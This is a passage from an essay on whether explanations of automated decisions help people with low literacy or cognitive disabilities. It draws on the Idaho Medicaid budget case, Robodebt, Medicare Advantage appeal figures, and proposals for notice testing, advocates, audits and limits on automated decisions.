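| $62,000 | $40,800 | $57,600 | −$4,400 |
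| $52,000 | $40,800 | $40,800 | −$11,200 |
| $32,000 | $40,800 | $24,000 | −$8,000 |

The rule treats three people with the same estimate very differently. It cut the last person's budget by $8,000 even though the formula estimated that they needed $8,800 more than last year. The state had put this example in a footnote to help people understand their budgets. A reader would need to be comfortable with percentages to notice the problem, and even then couldn't tell whether the mistake was in the rule or only in the footnote.

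The state argued that people with intellectual disabilities could find out why their budgets had changed by comparing this year's forms with last year's. Federal judge B. Lynn Winmill tried this for a woman whose budget had fallen by $8,668.41 and could not work out the reason. The form had changed, but her needs didn't appear to have changed.

The court refused to approve the notice because people need to know why a budget changed before they can decide whether to challenge it. The state had objected that explanations would require two more analysts, at $131,600 a year, and perhaps a new database costing millions. A former assessor thought listing the changed answers, with a reason for each, would take at most 30 minutes per person. For the programme's roughly 3,600 participants, that would be up to about 1,800 hours a year, or about one full-time job. Officials would also have had to describe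 any changes to the formula.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld a ban on cutting budgets without adequate notice. By March 2016 the district court had rejected three versions of the notice. The third let an assessor tick a box to confirm that she had "observed or verified" a change, without saying who or what had convinced her.

#### Who found the errors

Even a good notice would not have revealed the worst problem, the formula's faults, because they came from records about other people, which no participant could see. It might still have told a man that his budget had fallen because the assessor thought he could now dress himself, and he or his sister could have replied that he couldn't.

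The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes faults in the state's budget formula. The state started with 3,512 records but built the formula from only 733. It threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong, and many of the others had missing data or ID numbers that matched nobody. One record showed a budget of $24 million. The state estimated that 10% to 15% of participants would get too little, but it had never checked how many actually did. Earlier, when staff still reconsidered budgets on request, they raised 62% of those they reviewed.

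The participants knew they had lost support, and some found a lawyer. Finding out what was wrong then took a court order to disclose the formulas, three experts at a cost of over $40,000, and more than 2,000 hours of lawyers' and paralegals' time. In *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (Stanley, 2017), Eppink recalls that each official he asked how the formula worked named someone else who would know, until they were all "pointing around in a circle".

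Eppink was on the winning side, but the court reached similar conclusions about the data. Eppink also called it a lucky coincidence that the clients reached a legal aid lawyer with enough time to take the case.

#### What an appeal required

Participants could also appeal individually, without a lawsuit. They had to show that they needed a bigger budget for their "health and safety", a phrase that neither the legislature nor the department had defined. The official who reviewed appeals wanted evidence such as a psychological evaluation or a doctor's report. If she turned someone down, she didn't tell them why. The department also banned the assessor's scoring booklet from hearings, partly because its publisher held the copyright. Participants therefore couldn't use the booklet to prove that the assessor had added up their scores wrongly.

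Penny Klossner, a service coordinator who had helped with appeals, told the court that preparing one took hours of gathering documents and finding witnesses, and that the hearing usually lasted two to four hours. She said most of her clients couldn't read the notice, and almost none could have filled in the request for a hearing. She was describing only her own clients, but a state manager also testified that participants were supposed to rely on guardians and planning teams.

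About 39% of participants had no guardian, and 859 people had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them. In 2009 the state deleted a rule under which it paid coordinators to argue for people's unmet needs. When a lawyer asked the manager how the department made sure that someone with no family, and no coordinator willing to work unpaid, could still appeal, she said she was not aware that it did anything.

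The district court ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it violated the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. It added that notice and an explanation would mean little to a disabled person who had to appeal alone. The state had 90 days to produce four plans:

- to let participants see the parts of the scoring booklet they needed and use them at a hearing
- to find a suitable representative for every participant before confirming a cut
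- to define "health and safety" and list the evidence required
- to improve the formula and test it regularly

The second plan would require Idaho to get a commitment from a competent helper before making the cut. This goes further than the explanation rules in European law, which leave the affected person to find help.

#### Still waiting for a new formula

The two sides settled, and the court approved their agreement in January 2017. According to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*, the state would explain changes better in its notices and ask whether the person wanted help with an appeal. The state also agreed to replace the formula, with a target of 2019.

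Idaho chose a new assessment, but the publisher refused to share the manual with participants. After the court ruled that participants must be able to see the manual, the publisher stopped working with Idaho. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Judge Winmill held the department in contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline. The ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) shows that the state was still choosing an assessment in September 2025, 14 years after the cuts.

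The delay has hurt participants less than it might have. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* says that until the new system is ready, each person's budget stays at the highest level they have had since July 2011. Medicaid also pays trained coordinators to help with appeals. These protections cover everyone in the programme, including people who couldn't read the notice and never objected to it. A successful individual appeal would have restored only that person's budget, without changing the formula used for everyone else.

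### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used even simpler mathematics, and a clear letter might have exposed its mistake. From 2015 the government compared the income welfare recipients reported with their tax records, and demanded money back where the two seemed to differ. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax records covered a whole year, so the system often assumed that people had earned the same amount every fortnight, a method called income averaging.

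Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the rest. She truthfully reported no income for those 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads her pay over all 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden $13,000 while claiming benefits.

A letter to her could have read, "We took your pay for the year and assumed you earned the same every fortnight." Most people who had worked for only part of the year would see the mistake, including many who would need someone to read the letter to them. An explanation is most useful for this kind of error, where the affected person already knows the one fact needed to spot it. In Idaho, the mistakes were hidden in other people's records.

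Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that Robodebt letters did not explain why or how a debt had arisen, and that for certain periods they had no contact number. Recipients had to go online, check the tax figures and submit payslips and bank statements, some of them years old because the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year.

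Someone who didn't reply could end up with a debt based on the average. The government could then deduct money from their benefits, take their tax refund or send in debt collectors. In effect, it treated silence as an admission, even if the person had dementia and had put the letter in a drawer, or couldn't read it.

The National Indigenous Times' *Morrison government was warned "robodebt" would cause harm, especially in Indigenous communities* reports that in July 2018 the welfare agency, Centrelink, began sending letters to a small number of people it had identified as vulnerable or who lived in remote places. Some recipients objected, including one who told The Canberra Times about spending hours on the phone to Centrelink while "no one would listen". Accounts like this don't show how many vulnerable people paid without arguing, but The New Daily (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly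 recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. That is an average of about $2,000 each, a lot for someone on benefits but probably less than a lawyer would charge to fight the debt.

#### What ended the scheme

Some people appealed to a tribunal and won, because average income doesn't show what a person earned in a particular fortnight. The rulings cancelled individual debts but did not stop the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later recommended that the government publish important first-level tribunal decisions on social security and alert senior officials to significant cases.

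In 2019 Madeleine Masterton went to the Federal Court to have her debt wiped instead of using Centrelink's complaints process, because she wanted to prove more broadly that the debts were unlawful. Her debt was wiped. In November that year the government stopped basing debts on averages alone, and the Federal Court declared another recipient's debt unlawful.

Masterton told the inquiry in 2022 that she still didn't know how or why Centrelink had raised her debt. She could challenge it without an explanation because she had lawyers. The lack of an explanation mattered much more for people without lawyers, who had to persuade Centrelink themselves.

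Besides making recommendations about the wording of letters, the inquiry wanted Centrelink's parent agency to record anything that might affect a person's ability to respond, and to remove any feature that lets such a record expire automatically. It also wanted more face-to-face help and more social workers.

### How many people appeal

Court cases like these are rare, so they can't show how often people object to a refusal. Better figures come from Medicare Advantage plans, which are private health plans for Americans over 65 and some younger disabled people. The plans often require the insurer's approval before treatment. Insurers increasingly use AI in this process, but the published figures don't separate refusals that involved AI from the rest.

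In 2024 patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals of prior authorization, up from 7.5% in 2019. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* that 80.7% of these appeals succeeded at least in part. Appeals therefore overturned about 9% of all refusals at least in part (0.115 × 0.807 = 0.093). Because doctors can appeal for their patients, the share of refusals that patients appealed against themselves must be smaller than 11.5%.

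KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that 67% of appeals succeeded in 2025. That figure covers only non-urgent requests at the largest insurers, so the drop from 80.7% doesn't show that appeals have become less successful.

Some of the frailest patients need care after leaving hospital, such as rehabilitation after a stroke. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) describes what government inspectors found about three kinds of this care. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

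| Care requested | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

These patients, or people acting for them, appealed more often than Medicare Advantage patients in general. Even so, at least 64% of refusals for each kind of care went unchallenged. The first refusal delayed the care by five or six days on average.

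#### Were the other refusals wrong too?

For every 1,000 requests that insurers refused in 2024, about 115 led to an appeal and about 93 of those appeals succeeded. This success rate of about 81% can't be applied to all refusals, because the people who appealed were not a random sample and nobody tested the other 885 refusals.

If appeals always reach the right result, the 93 refusals that were overturned were wrong and the 22 that were upheld were right. The insurers might have made 300 wrong refusals in all, with patients appealing against 31% of the wrong ones and 3% of the right ones. Or they might have made 700, with patients appealing against 13% of the wrong ones and 7% of the right ones. Both cases produce the same 115 appeals and the same success rate. From the appeal figures alone, anywhere from 9% to 98% of all refusals could have been wrong.

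People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so unchallenged refusals may contain fewer mistakes than challenged ones. In the table, appeals succeeded most often where they were rarest, which is consistent with this, but three kinds of care are too few to establish a pattern. But the people who don't appeal may be the sickest or most confused, and their cases could be just as strong.

A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the insurer was wrong. The first request may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied. KFF also suggests that insurers may sometimes approve appeals to avoid an outside review. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the plan's public quality rating. In Medicaid managed care, which has no automatic outside review, 47% of appeals succeeded in 2025.

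An insurer could estimate how many of its unchallenged refusals were wrong by having independent doctors review a random sample, which wouldn't require patients to understand their refusal letters.

### What it costs to object

The FCA experiment tested whether people could recognise a lender's bad decision, but not whether they would fill in a form, find their bank statements and wait on the phone to challenge it. An experiment on whether people challenge decisions would have to ask them to do some of this work and count how many finished it.

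Herd and Moynihan (2018), in *Administrative Burden*, divide the work of dealing with the state into learning costs, compliance costs and psychological costs. An Idaho participant had to learn what "health and safety" meant and then obtain a doctor's report. Many Robodebt recipients also had the stress of an official letter suggesting they had been overpaid. Illness, poverty and failing memory make all of this harder, and they are often why someone needs the benefit.

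Help with paperwork can make a large difference, although the best evidence is about applying for benefits, not contesting decisions. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied the closure of local US Social Security Administration offices, where staff helped people apply for disability benefits. The number of people receiving these benefits in the surrounding areas fell by 16%, with some of the largest effects among people with little education.

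Simpler letters also get more people to respond. *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits* (Bhargava and Manoli, 2015) reports an experiment that sent new notices to 35,050 American taxpayers who hadn't claimed a tax credit after an earlier reminder. About 14% responded to a complex notice and 23% to a simpler one. But these people only had to claim money the government was already offering, whereas a refused loan applicant has to persuade a bank that it made a mistake.

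*Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) compared letters with personal help in a trial of about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but weren't receiving it. Over nine months, 6% of those who were sent nothing enrolled, compared with 11% of those who were sent information by post and 18% of those who were also offered help with the application by phone. The offer of personal help added more than the letters did, but most people still didn't enrol.

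The people who responded to the letters or the offer of help were also less sick and less poor than those who enrolled without either. A bank that added a helpline number to its refusal letters would probably get more appeals, but the extra callers might not be the customers who find the letters hardest to understand. The bank would have to phone customers itself to reach those who can't read the letter or have forgotten that it came.

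## What can accountability rest on if many people cannot use explanations?

Accountability can rest on duties that an institution must carry out even if the affected person never reads its explanation, such as testing its notices, reviewing its own refusals and letting outsiders audit its system. Few of these duties apply widely, and each can fail. Explanations are still worth giving, partly because people other than the affected person read them.

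### The case against relying on disclosure

The best-known critics are two American law professors. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) examined laws that make businesses and professionals give people standard information before a choice, such as the terms of a loan or the risks of an operation. This "mandated disclosure" is much broader than a notice that AI is involved. For it to work, lawmakers have to pick the right information, companies have to supply it properly, and customers have to notice, understand, remember and use it. These steps resemble those between a refusal letter and a successful appeal, and they fail in the same way.

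Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure "helps least those who need help most". In one of their examples, the cable company Comcast gave customers 30 days to opt out of a contract clause that sent disputes to private arbitration. Careful readers could opt out and keep their right to sue. Comcast would recover the cost of any lawsuits through everyone's bills, so customers who missed the clause would help pay for those lawsuits.

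Disclosure can also protect the company. American courts can strike out a very harsh contract term, often because the company hid it. A company that handed over the required form can argue that it hid nothing, and the court may uphold the term. Similarly, if a customer complains months after a bank refuses her, the bank could point to a clear refusal letter that gave her the reason and a deadline. Lawmakers may also consider the problem solved by disclosure and drop the harder work of regulating the contract terms themselves.

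Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument applies only partly to AI explanations. Most of the studies they reviewed concern information about an unfamiliar product or treatment, while a refusal letter concerns the reader's own life. Knowing their own circumstances helps people catch wrong data, as the FCA's credit experiment showed, but it helps much less with faulty logic. Ben-Shahar and Schneider were also too pessimistic about simpler writing, as redesigned consent forms have since done better than they expected. Their point about inequality is better supported, because the plain-language trials gave little sign that rewriting narrows the gap between weak and strong readers.

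*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) accepted that disclosure sometimes works. For example, hygiene grades in the windows of Los Angeles restaurants had influenced customers and led restaurants to clean up. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, was blunter, writing that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed". The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that the book overreaches and ignores many cases where disclosure seems to work. The evidence fits the milder 2010 position better.

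In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk (2025) raises a different objection, aimed at governments that use algorithms. For example, a child protection system might tell parents what they must change to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. This is a counterfactual explanation. The parents would have little choice but to obey, and they couldn't examine the reasoning behind it. The explanation would help them keep their child, but it would also give the state more power over how they live and imply that they were at fault, not the system.

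Pamuk thinks more technical detail wouldn't solve this, because ordinary people would depend on AI experts to interpret it, and many of those experts work for the companies that build the systems. Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system instead, by saying what it is for, what it is set up to maximise and who gains or loses from it. Someone with low literacy might not follow that justification either, but a disability charity could challenge it publicly without having to work out how one person's score was produced.

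### Why give reasons anyway?

Defenders of explanations can accept that most recipients won't use them. A letter explaining a decision can also inform a lawyer, journalist, regulator or relative, and one capable reader may be enough to expose a fault. Suppose a faulty rule leads a bank to wrongly refuse 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1 in 500 chance of showing the letter to someone who recognises the fault and can act on it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (499/500)^1,000, or about 86%. A successful challenge to the rule could help all 1,000, including those who couldn't read the letter.

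This works only for errors that many people share. If the bank mistypes one applicant's income, nobody else's letter contains the mistake, and her chance of reaching the right person is still 1 in 500. The letter must also show the fault. In Idaho, lawyers needed the budget formula and the records behind it to find the fault.

Expert readers therefore need different documents than the affected person does. CNTI's *Enhancing Algorithmic Transparency* makes a similar point about the algorithms that rank online content, where regulators, researchers, journalists and the public each need different access. In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc et al. (2023) call disclosure necessary but not sufficient for accountable AI. That is a good reason to open the system's records to outsiders, but a weaker reason to rely on the letter sent to the affected person.

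A duty to give reasons might also improve decisions before anyone reads the reasons. An official who has to write down why she is cutting a man's support may realise that she doesn't know. The Los Angeles restaurants that became cleaner once they had to display a grade are some evidence for this. But customers could understand the grade at a glance and eat elsewhere, so the restaurants are weaker evidence for explanations that many people cannot use.

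Idaho is evidence against the idea that having to explain decisions improves them, since having to send notices didn't lead the state to check how many people its formula was shortchanging. A bank can avoid thinking through its reasons if software writes them. Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency in Practice* found that people who build AI systems concentrate on accuracy and debugging, not on helping affected people understand decisions. Their managers rarely made transparency a priority, partly because they felt little pressure to comply with the law. Stricter enforcement might change this. A duty to explain is most likely to improve decisions when an official has to give a specific reason and somebody else checks it.

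Some philosophers defend giving people reasons for decisions on grounds other than the effects of doing so, so low appeal rates don't refute their argument. Pamuk cites Vredenburgh, who sets out moral grounds for a right to explanation, and Lazar, who argues that AI systems need explanations to be democratically legitimate. Similarly, a doctor tells a dying patient the diagnosis even when no treatment is left to try, because it is the patient's life.

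Evidence does matter to what counts as giving someone a reason. An agency that sends a woman a letter she can't read has hardly shown her respect, and sending her a false reason is worse. Respect may also require more than the usual AI explanation. Pamuk distinguishes explaining an outcome from justifying it. "Your postcode counted most" might be true and easy to read, but it doesn't justify counting the applicant's postcode at all.

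Sending reasons only to customers who seem likely to use them would also be disrespectful. A bank that stopped explaining decisions to people with an intellectual disability would be treating them worse because of a guess about their group, and the guess would often be wrong. In the driverless car study, most of the participants with an intellectual disability whose reading ability was recorded could read connected sentences. Ben-Shahar and Schneider don't suggest such a policy, since they object to mandates that cover everyone. But a bank that sends everyone the same letter isn't treating them equally either if some of them can't read it. Concern about discrimination is a reason to adapt the explanation, but it doesn't make the explanation a safeguard.

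### Testing notices on the people who receive them

An institution can find out whether people understand its letters by testing them on a sample of recipients first. Britain requires this of banks and other financial firms, though only "where appropriate". Under the FCA's *PRIN 2A.5 Consumer Duty*, a firm deciding whether to test should consider how important the customer's decision is, how much harm a misunderstanding could do and whether its customers are vulnerable. If a test reveals a problem, the firm must fix the letter. If a better letter wouldn't be enough, it may have to change the product or process instead.

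In its guidance, the FCA says that if far fewer customers respond to a letter than the firm expected, this is a sign that they didn't understand it. A bank that gets almost no appeals should therefore check whether customers understand its letter before concluding that its decisions are sound.

Firms have made uneven progress in testing whether customers understand their communications. The FCA, a financial regulator, surveyed 38 firms for *Consumer understanding* (2026). One tested every new product communication on vulnerable customers and redrafted it until they could correctly recall at least 80% of the key points. A smaller firm phoned three to five customers a fortnight and asked them to read back the main parts of their policy. But some firms that said they tested could provide little evidence of it, and several treated a lack of complaints as proof that customers understood. Some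 never tested with people who had accessibility needs, and the FCA saw little evidence that all firms compared results for different groups. The law firm Pinsent Masons highlights the FCA's rule of thumb that firms should test for good customer outcomes about as thoroughly as they test for sales.

#### What medicine labels show

Medicine regulators have more experience of this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to find out whether Americans could use the overdose drug naloxone without a doctor's help, so it designed a label with short steps and pictures. The FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study* describes how contractors tested the label in person in 2018. The 710 participants took a short reading test, and 237 had low literacy. Each read the label alone, imagined that a friend had overdosed and talked through what to do. Interviewers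 then asked about other situations and followed up with "Why do you say that?"

| What participants had to know | Normal literacy | Low literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Check for an overdose | 97.9% | 91.6% |
| Give a dose | 99.8% | 94.9% |
| Call 911 immediately | 94.7% | 81.4% |
| All three steps | 87.9% | 67.5% |

This result is encouraging for people with low literacy, and much better than Ben-Shahar and Schneider would lead readers to expect. It also shows why testers should report groups separately. The FDA had set pass marks for eight messages, and participants as a whole missed two of them. On their own, those with low literacy would have missed four, partly because results from a smaller group are less certain.

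The FDA accepted the label anyway. It reasoned that the score for calling 911 was close to the target, that the scoring had been strict and that people urgently needed the drug. It advised manufacturers to try better wording but let them keep the original if nothing worked better. This was reasonable for a medicine that saves lives. An agency cutting someone's benefits can't justify an unclear notice in the same way, because the person loses nothing if the agency waits until the notice is clear.

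European regulators require tests of the leaflets inside medicine packets. The Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Readability testing and bridging* describes the usual method, in which two rounds of ten people look up answers in the leaflet and give them in their own words. An answer counts as not found if the person takes more than about two minutes. At least 16 of the 20 must find and understand the answer to each question. The Norwegian agency wants participants without too much education, but the *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026) from HALMED, Croatia's medicines agency, define the pass mark in terms of "literate adults". A leaflet could pass without being tested on any poor readers.

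#### A test for a benefits notice

Suppose a benefits agency wants to send this notice after a computer compares its records:

"We are cutting your payment from $900 to $620 a month from 1 June. Our records show that your brother lives with you. If this is wrong, ring us by 20 May. We will keep paying you $900 while we check."

The agency should recruit people who would actually receive the notice, through job centres, adult literacy classes and day services, because an online panel would miss many of them. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends a proper reading test rather than relying on schooling. In the naloxone study, nearly three-quarters of the low-literacy adults had finished high school. That study excluded people who couldn't read English, but a benefits agency can't, because it sends notices to them too. It would need separate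 groups for people with low literacy, people with an intellectual disability and people with dementia, plus a comparison group of confident readers. Participants should be able to ask a support person for help if they would do so at home, and the researcher should record who helped.

The test task should resemble what a claimant has to do. The researcher tells each person, "Imagine that you live alone. Your brother moved out last year," then hands over the notice and asks what they would do. To pass, they must say that the record about the brother is wrong and that they would ring by 20 May. They must also accept a second notice whose record is correct. The researcher should ask for a reason each time, as the FDA advises, to rule out lucky guesses. A more realistic version would use people's own circumstances. The FDA recommends something similar for certain medicines, asking people to decide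 from the label whether the drug is suitable for them.

The agency must set the pass mark before the test, or it will be tempted to accept whatever score it gets. Say it chooses 80% for every group. Of 40 people with low literacy, 24 pass, which is 60%. Another 40 people might do better or worse, so the agency needs a range. A standard formula gives the limits of a 95% interval, where *p* is the share who passed, *n* is the number of people and *z* is 1.96:

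[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 40, the interval runs from about 45% to 74%. The whole range is below 80%, so the notice has failed, and the agency can't attribute the failure to the small sample.

Passing is harder to prove. The FDA's rule requires the bottom of the confidence interval to be above the pass mark. If the mark were 80%, 37 of 40 people (93%) or 172 of 200 (86%) would have to succeed. The European rule is much looser, because it accepts 16 out of 20, a score consistent with a true rate anywhere from 58% to 92%.

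After a failed test, the agency should first look at the wrong answers. If people missed the deadline, it could move the date to the top and test the new version on different people. If they thought they had to ask their brother to leave, the problem is more serious. Suppose the agency sends 10,000 of these notices a year, including 2,000 to people with low literacy. At a 40% failure rate, about 800 of those 2,000 people couldn't use the notice, though the true figure could be between about 530 and 1,110.

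If a second version fails too, the agency should change the process, as the FCA expects of banks. It could ring each person and ask, "Does your brother live with you?", which is easier to understand than an explanation, and wait for the answer before cutting anyone's payment.

Passing the test wouldn't prove that claimants will act. The FDA says these studies don't predict behaviour, and someone who answers a researcher's questions correctly may still not open the real letter. The agency handling the claims would have to keep counting how many people ring.

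### Supporters and advocates

Ben-Shahar and Schneider observe that people who face a hard choice generally look for advice, not data. Supported decision-making builds on this habit. The person chooses someone to go through the options with them and help them communicate, but makes the decision themselves, whereas under guardianship the guardian can decide. An advocate is usually a trained outsider who helps the person put their case, which matters most for people with no family nearby.

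The UN disability convention requires states to provide access to this kind of support. England's Care Act 2014 requires councils to arrange an independent advocate for anyone who would have substantial difficulty taking part in decisions about their care and has no suitable friend or relative to help. No such duty applies when a bank refuses a loan. In Idaho, Medicaid now pays coordinators to help people appeal against cuts to their disability budgets.

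The best evidence that personal help gets more people to act comes from the Pennsylvania trial of food assistance, though applying for a benefit is easier than overturning a decision. A relative can make understanding worse, as one Easy Read study found, or steer the person towards whatever is least trouble for the relative. A professional advocate has less reason to steer the person this way, but may depend on funding from the agency whose decisions they challenge.

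Advocates can also only help people they know about. A rule that makes people ask for an advocate will miss many who can't read the letter offering one. The agency would do better to ask each person, before making a cut, whether they want help, and to contact the advocate itself if they consent.

### Human review without an appeal

An institution could also have a person check every refusal, whether or not anyone objects. Most laws don't require this. The GDPR and its British counterpart let people ask for human intervention, so they again have to act first. Medicare Advantage comes closer by automatically sending rejected appeals to an outside reviewer, but someone still has to file the first appeal.

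Automatic review could make a large difference even with mediocre reviewers. In the invented example of 100 wrongly refused borrowers, only two or three got a loan by appealing. A reviewer who noticed just one wrong refusal in five would help 20, regardless of how well the borrowers could read. In Idaho, staff raised most of the budgets they reconsidered on request, although people with strong cases may have been more likely to ask.

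The main danger is that the reviewer simply agrees with the system. When Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into groups for different kinds of help, job centre staff could overrule it but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. People playing lenders in an experiment by He and colleagues also often went along with the AI when it was wrong. A bank could reduce this risk by having reviewers judge each case before they see the system's decision. It could also include some decisions it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers catch.

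A reviewer also can't tell when an income of $5,000 is a typing error, because it looks like any other low income, and only the applicant knows that it is wrong. Applicants are better at spotting wrong data than faulty logic, so it would make sense to divide the work. The bank could ask applicants to confirm a few facts before it decides, aloud if necessary, and make its own staff responsible for judging whether those facts justify a refusal.

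### Audits that separate the groups

An audit can reveal a pattern that neither a customer nor a reviewer of single cases would see. Independent auditors get access to the system and its records, then measure how often it wrongly refuses people in different groups. An overall rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. If a bank wrongly refuses 5% of 900 confident readers and 20% of 100 poor readers, its overall rate is only 6.5%. Auditors should also count how many people in each group received the notice, objected and won.

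New York City requires yearly audits of automated hiring tools, with results broken down by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by disability or literacy. Compliance also looks poor. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Employers had some freedom to decide whether the law applied to them, so a missing report didn't prove that they had broken it.

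Audits by literacy or disability would be difficult because banks rarely know how well their customers read, and many people don't want to tell a lender about a disability. Auditors could recruit volunteers through disability organisations and adult literacy classes and follow their applications. They would need many volunteers, since small groups give uncertain results. Pamuk adds that auditors have to decide what counts as fair, which is a political question as much as a technical one. So the people affected should have a say in what the audit measures.

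### Complaints on behalf of a group

If an organisation can complain on behalf of everyone harmed by a faulty rule, one person who understands the problem can help thousands who don't. The GDPR lets people authorise a suitable non-profit organisation to complain for them, and allows EU countries to let such organisations act without being asked. In Britain, certain consumer bodies can send a regulator a "super-complaint", which the regulator must answer within 90 days.

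In 2005 Citizens Advice, a British charity, made a super-complaint about payment protection insurance, which lenders had sold alongside loans, often to people who could never have claimed on it. Few customers could have shown on their own how widespread the problem was. Firms paid back about £38 billion, but the money took years to arrive, and most people had to claim it themselves before a deadline in 2019. A collective complaint protects people who can't read the letters only if the remedy reaches them automatically, as it did in Idaho.

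These complaints work better for systematic faults than for single mistakes. They also depend on organisations that have money, lawyers and enough contact with affected people to notice a pattern. A charity that helps people with dementia may have no money or lawyers to spare for a dispute about a credit model.

### Limits on automated decisions

Lawmakers could also forbid computers to make certain decisions alone. The GDPR already does this for significant decisions, with broad exceptions, and its preamble says that such automated decisions should not concern children. The GDPR contains no similar protection for adults with a cognitive disability.

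Extending the ban to them would have drawbacks. A bank would have to find out who has an intellectual disability or dementia, and people might have to disclose a diagnosis to get a fair hearing. The ban would not help people who read badly because they left school early. The bank might also take weeks to answer a disabled customer when everyone else gets a decision in seconds, or quietly avoid such customers because they cost more. Human prejudice can also be harder for an auditor to measure than bias in an automated system.

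Limiting which decisions software can make alone avoids much of this. Since 2025, California has required a licensed health professional, not an algorithm, to make any health insurer's decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The patient doesn't have to prove a disability or know that the rule exists. A similar rule for benefits could let software approve or raise a payment alone, but require an official to speak to the person before cutting one. It would protect people who can't read the notice or who forget that it came, provided the official has the time and authority to overrule the software.
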